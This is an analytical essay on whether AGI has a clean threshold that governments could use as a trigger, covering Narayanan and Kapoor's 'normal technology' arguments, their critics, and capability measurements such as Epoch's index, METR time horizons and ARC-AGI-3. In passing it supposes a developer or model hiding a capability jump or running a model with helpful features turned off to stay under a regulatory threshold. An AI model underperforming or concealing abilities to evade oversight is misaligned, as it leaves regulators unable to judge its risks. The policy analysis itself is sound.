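Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralisation is probably net bad, mainly because it concentrates power. It also thinks that how well a single project is designed matters more than whether there is one project or several. Its conclusion depends partly on its estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 per cent. Someone who thought the risk was 50 per cent could accept most of the analysis and still prefer one project, if it would be slower and more careful.

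The conclusion also assumes that the US government could secure several projects well enough to stop China from stealing the weights. That looks optimistic, since no developer had reached SL5 by 2026 and each extra site would need its own vetted staff and specialised hardware. If the government can properly protect only one site, the case for a single project is considerably stronger than Forethought acknowledges.

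## The argument that AI has no clean threshold

Supporters of one national project and supporters of several both assume that a government will know when an AGI exists or is about to. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it will not, and deny that AI has a clean threshold. They argued this in a May 2025 essay, "AGI is not a milestone", in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. OpenAI had just released o3, a model trained to search the web and use other software while reasoning. Some prominent commentators, including the economist Tyler Cowen, thought o3 was AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor took the disagreement as evidence for their view, because a momentous milestone ought to be obvious once somebody has passed it.

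### A bomb test and a model release

In the Manhattan Project, a working bomb made sense as a goal for two reasons. An explosion left no doubt that the builders had succeeded, and the weapon had immediate effects, since it helped to end the war and then reshaped world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI would have neither property. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI matters because of the large effects people expect from it.
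2. On the day of release, observers can examine only the system, not its effects.
3. The system's properties do not settle what its effects will be. Those also depend on the products people build with it, on workplaces and laws, and on how much freedom people give it.
4. So nobody can tell on the day of release whether a system will have the effects that the word AGI promises.
5. A company's announcement that it has built an AGI is therefore "not an actionable event", and gives businesses and governments no reason to change their plans.

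The argument depends mostly on the third step. Much of the support for that step comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer essay the two had published a month earlier, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. But if some dangerous effects follow almost directly from what a system can do, a government could have good reason to act on the day of release, even if the rest of the economy changed slowly.

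A small test of this conclusion came in September 2026, when OpenAI claimed that its new model marked the arrival of AGI, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The White House's main steps that month were a voluntary accord and an order about vocabulary, and neither depended on whether the claim was true. In June, the Commerce Department had stopped access to Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, without calling it an AGI. Both events fit the prediction that officials have no use for the label. But officials also had a separate reason to ignore OpenAI's announcement, because the company had an interest in making it: its contract with Microsoft had for years attached consequences to AGI.

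### Three kinds of definition

Narayanan and Kapoor sort the many definitions of AGI into three kinds, based on a system's impact, its internals or its behaviour, and find a flaw in each.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its impact, as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Any system that met this definition would certainly matter, but nobody can test for it in a laboratory, because meeting it depends on the world as well as the system. For example, society will not let an AI run large medical experiments on people, so an AI cannot fully replace a medical researcher, however capable it is. The set of tasks that counts as "economically valuable work" also changes, because when machines take over a task, its price tends to fall and people turn to other work.

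Some definitions of AGI are based on a system's internal workings, such as whether it understands cause and effect, plans, or learns as people do. Researchers cannot easily observe any of this, so they look for behaviour that seems to imply it. The best-known attempt is the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. Language models can arguably pass it now, but they lack most of the abilities that people once expected of any machine that could. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to transform much of the economy long before it resembles a human mind in every respect.

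The most common definitions of AGI rely on behaviour, usually test scores. Developers then improve the scores without necessarily making the system more useful. The forecasting site Metaculus, for instance, defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave parity a 95 per cent chance of arriving by 2040, but a machine that passed the exams might still be unable to replace a single professional.

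For a government, the objection to impact definitions is close to decisive, because confirmation would come too late. The objection to behavioural definitions is weaker, because it shows only that exams are poor tests. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept that other tests could work. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) describes a plan to turn their testing project, HAL, into an early-warning system that would detect when AI agents had crossed the capability thresholds for transformative effects in particular fields. They consider crossing such thresholds necessary for those effects, though not always sufficient. So they reject a single threshold for AGI but accept several narrower ones, and a government could use one of those as its trigger.

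### Capability and power

People who fear AGI often expect a critical point after which humans could no longer stay in control. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this confuses capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, with power, the ability to change the environment. They argue that capability is a property of the system, while people determine how much power it has. They note that Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI" begins with capabilities such as proving unsolved theorems and then moves on to ordering materials and directing experiments, which somebody would have to permit. *AI as Normal Technology* lists ordinary engineering methods for limiting a system's power, including giving it only the access its task requires, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically.

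The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), objects that intelligence and power have always gone together. She argues that the most powerful people may not be the cleverest, but they hire clever people such as physicists. She adds that armies and companies are already giving AI consequential work, and that the race between developers rewards those who take risks. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect badly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be good business, and regulation to cover the cases where commercial incentives fall short. The blogger has a point, because people who could withhold power from a system may still have strong reasons to grant it. A government that thought it was losing a war, for example, would have few commercial reasons for caution.

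Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power gives some support to one part of the controlled-AI scenario. A government that runs an AGI in a sealed facility is withholding power from a capable system, which they consider feasible. But a rival that stole the weights would gain the capability and decide for itself how much power to give the system, so the government would need to guard the weights just as closely however carefully it used the AGI.

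### How long the effects take

The economic part of the argument divides progress into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals and firms adopt the products, and institutions slowly reorganise around them. Electric motors brought factories few productivity gains for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once owners had redesigned whole factories around production lines. Generative AI also spread widely before people used it much. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used it, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview in Persuasion, Narayanan still expected the main effects to take decades.

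Narayanan's critics dispute the pace. oliviahelens points out that smartphones and social media took years to spread, not decades, and that a survey of adults misses businesses whose software calls on a model automatically. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also denies that advanced AI would spread slowly, and predicts a profound jump in capability within two to ten years. Some evidence from late 2026 favours Narayanan. thezvi reports in the weekly newsletter *AI #193* that Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, said in November that he still came across Fortune 100 companies with no coding agents.

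However, slow adoption by large companies is weak evidence of how quickly an intelligence agency would adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of both of their 2025 essays. In May 2026 they also conceded, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. Their diffusion argument, like Ding's, is therefore much weaker for military uses than for the civilian economy.

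### The case against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation policies try to limit how many people can obtain a powerful capability, and the controlled-AI scenario is the extreme case. Narayanan and Kapoor think such policies cannot work for AI because the knowledge needed to train capable models is already widespread and a state can easily afford to train them. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost, so a government would need increasingly harsh measures to maintain the same restriction.

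They also think that restriction creates new dangers. If many organisations depend on the same few models, one flaw exposes all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Windows. Fewer researchers would have the deep access that safety work requires. And a society that relied on keeping AI scarce would have few other defences if the weights leaked.

Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2026 essay replies to an article by the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepts that AI will affect jobs slowly but thinks its risks might justify extraordinary government action, such as forbidding companies to sell dangerous models. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nonproliferation can delay the spread of such models by a few months at most. Nuclear controls were enormously costly but partly enforceable, because a bomb requires enriched uranium. They say AI has no equivalent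 physical bottleneck. To enforce real scarcity, officials would have to control open-weight models and online access, and perhaps license every release. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of such measures to specify where they would stop.

They describe three features that make an intervention extraordinary: it acts on anticipated harm, it burdens people who would not commit the harm themselves, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. Commerce's order against Fable 5, issued the following month, had all three.

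Narayanan and Kapoor would invest instead in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They want to screen orders for synthetic biological material, help schools and hospitals test their defences, and pay people who find software flaws. These measures work no matter who built the model. But they require money, legislation and cooperation between agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that Washington is bad at all three.

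The claim about bottlenecks goes too far, since advanced chips are a bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that pre-release testing could give defenders time to prepare, so even a few months can be useful. But their estimate agrees well with the lags that Epoch AI and AISI measured, and it damages the containment scenario even if AGI has a clean threshold, because rivals might have their own AGI within a year of the first.

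### What the authors have changed since 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more pessimistic about whether people could recognize an AGI. In May 2025 they wrote that people could identify one only in retrospect. By September they thought people might not know even then, partly because the concept is so imprecise. *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, still listed "AGI is not a milestone" among their foundational work in September 2026.

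They have always allowed one exception. If AI systems could improve their own successors without limit, known as recursive self-improvement, some effects might arrive suddenly. In May 2025 they said that they could be wrong to doubt this and that society needed early warning of it. But they saw it as separate from AGI, since either could come without the other. In September they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it, and that a better design would not remove obstacles outside the AI system, such as the slow work of experimenting on people and organisations.

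The exception was more prominent by July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said his and Kapoor's framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurred. He took the possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it, and he denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, thezvi quoted a warning in Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public that the company might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Meeting that definition would still fall short of unlimited self-improvement, but it is the kind of early sign that Narayanan and Kapoor wanted somebody to watch for.

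### Sceptics who go further

Narayanan and Kapoor expect very capable AI. Narayanan describes a future in which company heads could leave most big decisions to AI advisers. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this future already contains something close to AGI. Other sceptics doubt that AI this capable is coming at all.

The security scholar Jon Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. He argues that AI can predict and automated weapons can act, but judgement about goals and values remains a human function because computers don't care about anything. He also argues that exaggeration is profitable, since talk of AGI brings investment to AI companies and talk of a Chinese AGI brings budgets to defence contractors. Finally, he finds the stories about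 AI contradictory. A book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and others, for example, treats AI as a source of both order and chaos, and Lindsay objects that any conclusion can be drawn from a contradiction.

That last argument is weak, because contradictory predictions about a technology's effects are no evidence that engineers can't build it. His estimate also depends on a very demanding definition of AGI as a single system that exceeds human ability in all cognitive areas. An AI could fall far short of that and still find software flaws better than any foreign intelligence service. His point about incentives is more useful, and Hanna and Bender (2025) make a similar one in *The Myth of AGI*. They call AGI a "vague signifier" whose definitions mostly suit the people trying to build it. A company with an interest in claiming AGI can still be right, but a government should not act on the company's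 announcement alone.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues in *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* that a machine with unlimited general intelligence and goals of its own is a myth. He thinks the myth distracts governments from particular applications of AI, which they could regulate field by field. Planners of a national project worry that a government without a clean threshold might miss an AGI, whereas Mueller and Lindsay worry that it might nationalise an industry because of a false alarm.

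Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, takes no position in *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025) on whether AGI will arrive. She classes it with the internet and the radio spectrum as a non-kinetic technology, which bystanders cannot see in use. Arms control has historically depended on tests, quantities or uses that others could observe, and she finds that states have made only informal or cooperative arrangements for technologies that lack these observable signs. The pattern has exceptions, such as autonomous weapons, which are plainly visible in use but, by her own account, subject only to a political declaration. Her comparison still supports Narayanan and Kapoor on observability, and it does not rely on their claims about the economy.

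### The line between narrow and general

The same model can be general or narrow, so officials would struggle to avoid defining AGI by controlling every general system and leaving narrow ones alone. A developer can specialise a general model by training it further on legal documents, telling it to answer only questions about tax, or connecting it to one company's database. None of these steps necessarily removes its other abilities.

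Tools can also broaden a model's abilities. AI Snake Oil gives the example of chess, which language models play moderately well at best. A model that can search the web and run programs could download a chess engine and beat any human. This would not change its weights, so an inspector who tested the model without tools would find a mediocre player. Devin's scaffolding likewise improved GPT-4 without changing its weights. A government that took only the weights might be taking the less important part of the system.

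Developers can also build a general system out of narrow parts. Gideon Lichfield, a former editor of *Wired*, imagined in the *Taipei Times* in April 2025 that people would have dozens of single-minded AI agents, and perhaps another agent to manage them. He thought the result would still not be general, because the manager could pursue only the goals its user set. That seems wrong for the purposes of control, because a government would care what the whole system could do. A firm with a lawyer, an accountant and an engineer can do things that none of them can do alone. Lichfield considers even today's language models narrow in an important sense, since one might pass a bar exam and then botch a legal brief, but most people call these models general because they can attempt both.

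Narayanan and Kapoor treat generality as a matter of degree. They picture a ladder on which each step reduces the work needed to make a computer do something new. Machine learning was one such step because it let engineers collect examples instead of writing rules for every task. But the remaining work can be considerable when mistakes have serious consequences. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers could not let self-driving cars learn by crashing, so they needed more than two decades to make them work.

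"Levels of AGI", published by Google DeepMind in 2023, set out five levels and treated breadth and skill as separate dimensions. It rated AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as general but only "Emerging". This was clearer than asking whether either system was intelligent. But the scheme had only two grades of breadth, so it did not specify how many kinds of task a system must handle to count as general.

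The company's newer framework, published in 2026, compares a system with people on ten cognitive abilities, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, instead of giving it a single level. This profile describes an uneven system better but makes a worse trigger, because officials still have to combine the ten results. Suppose one system scores 80 out of 100 on every ability, while another scores 100 on eight and zero on the other two, learning and memory. Both average 80, but only the first could be trained for a new job the way a human recruit is.

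### Four separate claims

People who say that AI has no clean threshold may mean any of four things. The containment scenario can survive some of them.

| Claim | Does the scenario need it to be false? |
|---|---|
| People have not agreed on a definition of AGI | No. A government can choose its own definition. |
| Capability does not jump | No. A gradual rise can still end in a system worth guarding, although a jump would be easier to notice. |
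| Effects do not jump | In part. The holder must gain something important before rivals catch up, but the wider economy can change slowly. |
| Nobody can recognise the moment | Yes. Officials must be able to tell that the time has come while few others have the system. |

The first claim is plainly true, but it proves little about the others. Astronomers argued for years over the definition of a planet without doubting that Jupiter was much larger than the Moon.

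Narayanan and Kapoor are not entirely consistent about whether AI capabilities improve gradually. "AGI is not a milestone" denies that AGI would be a discontinuity in the properties of AI systems, but *AI as Normal Technology* allows that methods might improve suddenly. Their argument does not depend on gradual improvement, because they think products and institutions would slow the effects of even a sudden advance.

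A small gain in capability can also have a large effect. A van that can drive itself on 99 per cent of a route still needs a driver until it can manage the last 1 per cent. Something similar could happen in AI research if people were still needed for only one step and a new model could do it. So capability can improve smoothly and still have sudden effects.

The scenario depends most on the fourth claim being false, and that claim is partly independent of the other three. Officials could miss a sudden leap if the company or the model hid it, and they could easily recognise a gradual advance if they had agreed on a good test beforehand. They could act on a demonstrated ability, such as breaking into defended networks, without having to identify the system as AGI, as long as the test came early enough and courts and companies believed the result. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against an AGI threshold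 doesn't rule this out, and their plans for HAL suggest they think it is feasible in at least some fields.

However, a trigger based on one hazard would hardly justify seizing all of a company's models and staff. To do that, officials would have to argue that the system was dangerous or valuable in so many ways that controlling one of them was not enough, which raises the question of how general it is again.

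### Day, night and twilight

Critics are right that a blurred boundary around AGI would not show that systems on either side were alike. Day and night are clearly different, even though no exact second separates them. As oliviahelens argues, a technology can arrive gradually and still differ in kind from everything before it.

The same critic says that intelligence can have many dimensions and still allow a ranking. That is true only when one mind is at least as good as another on every dimension, or nearly so, as a person is compared with a mouse. Today's AI systems exceed most people at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy, so any overall ranking depends on how much weight one gives each ability. Reasonable people can therefore disagree about the middle of the scale even when the ends are clear.

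A rule, unlike a description, has to settle borderline cases. Traffic laws settle dusk with a convention, such as requiring headlights from half an hour after sunset. This works because anyone can look up the time of sunset, no driver can change it, and an error of ten minutes does little harm. A convention for AGI would have none of these advantages, because nobody can calculate in advance when the threshold will be crossed, developers can influence the tests, and a mistake could put a company out of business or make a country lose its lead.

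How long the dispute lasts also matters. AI had reached Google DeepMind's lowest level of AGI by 2023. Some commentators considered o3 to be AGI in the spring of 2025, and OpenAI announced AGI in September 2026, but many researchers still disagreed. The dispute has lasted about three years so far, while Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. If those figures are any guide, a government that waited for the dispute to end would find its rivals already well into the same disputed period, and perhaps seven months from an undisputed AGI of their own.

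## What the measurements show

A jump in AI capability would be easier for officials to notice than a gradual rise. Epoch AI's capabilities index and METR's time horizon, which both track many models over several years, show fairly steady progress, at a faster pace since 2024. Scores on individual tests can rise much more suddenly. On one, the best score went from almost nothing to well over half in six months.

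### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is a poor ruler for long-term progress, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100 per cent. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI also used to measure the lag of open-weight models, combines many benchmarks by the method of Ho and colleagues' *Rosetta Stone* paper. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

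score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimates all the values together from the known scores, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link them. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

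Because the formula gives an S-shaped curve, steady progress can look sudden on any one benchmark. With s = 1, a model three units below the benchmark's difficulty scores 5 per cent. Each further unit of capability raises the score to 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and then 95 per cent. The first unit adds 7 points and the third adds 23, although the model improved by the same amount each time. The blogger Zvi argues that most fixed benchmarks have this shape because their easy and hard questions are closer in difficulty than people think.

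The index has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It has gained 14 points a year since then, compared with the 6 points a year that Epoch AI finds for models without this kind of reasoning.

The index came closest to a jump when reasoning models arrived. The record was 130 in June 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini raised it to 136.6 in September, and o1 raised it to 142.7 in December. That six-month gain of nearly 13 points equals about two years of progress at the older pace. From then until June 2026, no new record beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points, while the uncertainty around a typical recent score was five or six points wide. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 159 to 166. Officials watching the index would have seen a new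 record every month or two, usually with a gain too small to distinguish from noise.

Extending Epoch AI's trend line beyond June gives a score of about 168 for a record-setting model in mid-November 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 164 to 174. According to Zvi, GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the index that month. In an analysis of data up to late 2025, Epoch dated the speed-up slightly earlier, to April 2024, and found that METR's time horizons also began to grow 40 per cent faster in October of that year.

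An index of released models might miss a more recent change. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), investigators also saw results from models that Anthropic had not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a one-time jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

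The evidence for the doubling is weaker than the evidence for Epoch's trend. *Epoch AI*, an online note about the institute, explains that Anthropic uses its own version of the index with many private benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Infobae reports that METR warned that this version measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

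### METR's time horizon

To find a model's time horizon, METR gives it a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, and records or estimates how long skilled people need for each one. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours. It does not mean that the model can run for only two hours, or that it can do half of all two-hour office jobs.

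The same curve also gives an 80 per cent horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that this horizon is always much shorter and is the better guide to how much work people can hand over without checking the result.

METR expanded its task set in January 2026, raising the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals. The January estimates were about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, though a correction in March lowered recent values by up to a fifth. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on the update, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial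 and error with rewards) took up a sizeable share of developers' compute.

The models soon reached the limit of what the task suite could measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. When she wrote again in early March, Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, did not take that number literally, because the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. It was so wide because the suite had few very long tasks and the model could already do most of the rest. METR considers any reading above 16 hours on that suite unreliable, so officials could not have used the suite to enforce a threshold of, say, one month of human work.

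The scale may also be uneven below the ceiling. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model could move through the easier range quickly and appear to have made a breakthrough.

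METR published a new version on 20 November, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The title of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer has checked. This is harder when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

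The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks forecasters have already extrapolated the METR trend too far. He compares it with OpenAI's data on its own research work. In that data, the length of task that agents completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This is a good argument against converting a benchmark horizon directly into months of automated office work. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because a computer can often check whether an attempt succeeded.

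Officials who wanted to use the time horizon as a trigger might also lack a measurement when they needed one. METR says on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it has limited capacity and may publish a measurement long after a model's release or skip the model entirely.

### A test that jumped

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the aim and the rules, and then plan a solution. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September.

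ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes Astra as "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". Some of the suddenness comes from the S-curve. If ARC-AGI-3 follows the formula behind Epoch's index, the rise from 0.5 to 30 per cent required more than three times the capability gain of the rise from 30 to 63 per cent, so most of the improvement came before Astra. Still, the whole rise happened within six months, which is fast whether measured by score or by capability.

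On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same games with different supporting software, which testers call a harness. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit in its memory. These features help when the model has to remember what it has already tried.

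| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a law had set the trigger at 50 per cent, Astra would have crossed it at three settings with the Standard harness and stayed below it at the other three. With the Provider Adapter, it would have crossed it at every setting, even with no reasoning. Developers knew before Astra's release how much the harness mattered. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's results.

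The press compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which made the improvement look larger than it was. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's launch coverage made the same mistake.

The right harness depends on the purpose of the test. The Standard harness is better for comparing developers fairly, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. A government that wants to know what a system could do in a rival's hands should instead use the most favourable setup anyone can build. It would also have to write that setup into the rule, because otherwise a developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could submit its model with the helpful features turned off.

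ARC Prize did not consider Astra an AGI, even with a score of 99.9 per cent. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra did well on one measure of efficiency: with the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96 per cent of levels. But the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real work, and ARC Prize had stated at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation instead. A government that had adopted ARC-AGI-3 as its trigger would have had to decide whether to act on a result that the test's designers considered insufficient.

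Other measures showed a much smaller improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that Astra scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. This put Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1, which was already on sale. Averaging makes a large gain in one ability look smaller, so a broad index can understate a change that might matter a great deal to a specialist.

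### How a smooth gain can look sudden

The way a task is scored can also make a gradual improvement look abrupt. Suppose a task has 30 steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the model completes the task with probability p³⁰.

| Success at each step (p) | Success at the 30-step task | Number of steps it can complete half the time |
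|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | about 7 |
| 95% | 21% | about 14 |
| 99% | 74% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 97% | about 693 |

As p rises from 90 to 99 per cent, a good model goes from nearly useless to fairly dependable at finishing whole tasks, although its score on individual steps improves only slightly. The last column also suggests why time horizons can grow exponentially, since cutting the error rate tenfold makes tasks about ten times as long feasible. Real systems do not fit the formula exactly, because they can correct some of their own mistakes and because one misunderstanding can spoil many steps at once.

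Researchers argued about this effect in 2022 and 2023 under the name "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. This worried people concerned with safety, because a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

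Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came largely from the scoring. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two measures. One gave credit only for an exactly correct answer, and the other only for picking the right option in a multiple-choice question. When the researchers gave GPT-3 models partial credit for sums that were nearly right, performance improved smoothly with size. They also produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough measure.

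Later work only partly supported their view. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found that performance on some tests stayed at chance until a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even on smoother measures. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues trained small models further on a specific task, which made the jump in performance appear at a smaller scale. In some cases, this let them predict whether a model with up to four times the training compute would have the ability.

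Many of the jumps were therefore artefacts of scoring, but they still mattered to anyone who needed the whole task done. An accountant, for example, cannot use a total with one wrong digit. For an attacker who needs all 32 steps of AISI's simulated network attack, raising the reliability of each step from 95 to 99 per cent would, by the same formula, raise the chance of completing the attack from 19 to 72 per cent.

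AISI records how far a model gets through the attack as well as whether it finishes, so its testers can see progress while the success rate is still close to zero. This can give officials some warning, but they would need to know which steps matter, which is much easier for a network attack than for general intelligence.

### Turning generality into a number

In October 2025 a large group led by Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, tried to measure generality directly. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The group drew ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research into how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. It gave each ability a weight of 10 per cent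 and tested two models.

| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving it accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
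| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but none for storing what it learned, so it could solve a hard problem one day and have no memory of it the next. Developers partly compensate by giving the model a very long text to work from or a database to search, but the group does not accept these as substitutes for memory.

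The weights are hard to defend as more than a convention. Speed counts as much as reasoning, and hearing as much as mathematics. GPT-5 would score 68 instead of 57 if the three school subjects at the top of the table made up half of the total, and 46 if they made up a tenth. The group acknowledges that other weights are possible and says it chose equal ones to prioritize breadth. It also warns that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero on memory storage would in effect have amnesia.

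Fares Fourati tries to correct for this in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). He combines the ten scores under a range of rules, some of which penalise weak abilities heavily, and GPT-5's result falls to about 24 per cent.

A government could still use the ten scores, for example by requiring a minimum in each ability instead of a certain total. A system that couldn't store new memories would then not count as general, however well it scored on everything else. But the rule would also exempt a dangerous system whose only weakness was in one ability, such as hearing.

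### Uneven abilities

A single number is most useful if different abilities rise together, and to a considerable extent they do. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that one underlying factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in standard benchmark scores across publicly available models. A model's score in one subject is therefore a decent guide to its scores in others.

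Part of that agreement comes from comparing strong models with much weaker ones. Among the leading models of a given month, the ranking depends on the test. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores from November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 led on a programming benchmark, with 69.9 per cent against 61.2 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but Carbon led on business workflows. Fable 5.2's improvement over the previous version also varied by test. Its programming score rose moderately, from 56.3 to 69.9 per cent, while its score for controlling a simulated two-armed robot more than doubled, from 27.6 to 64.9 per cent.

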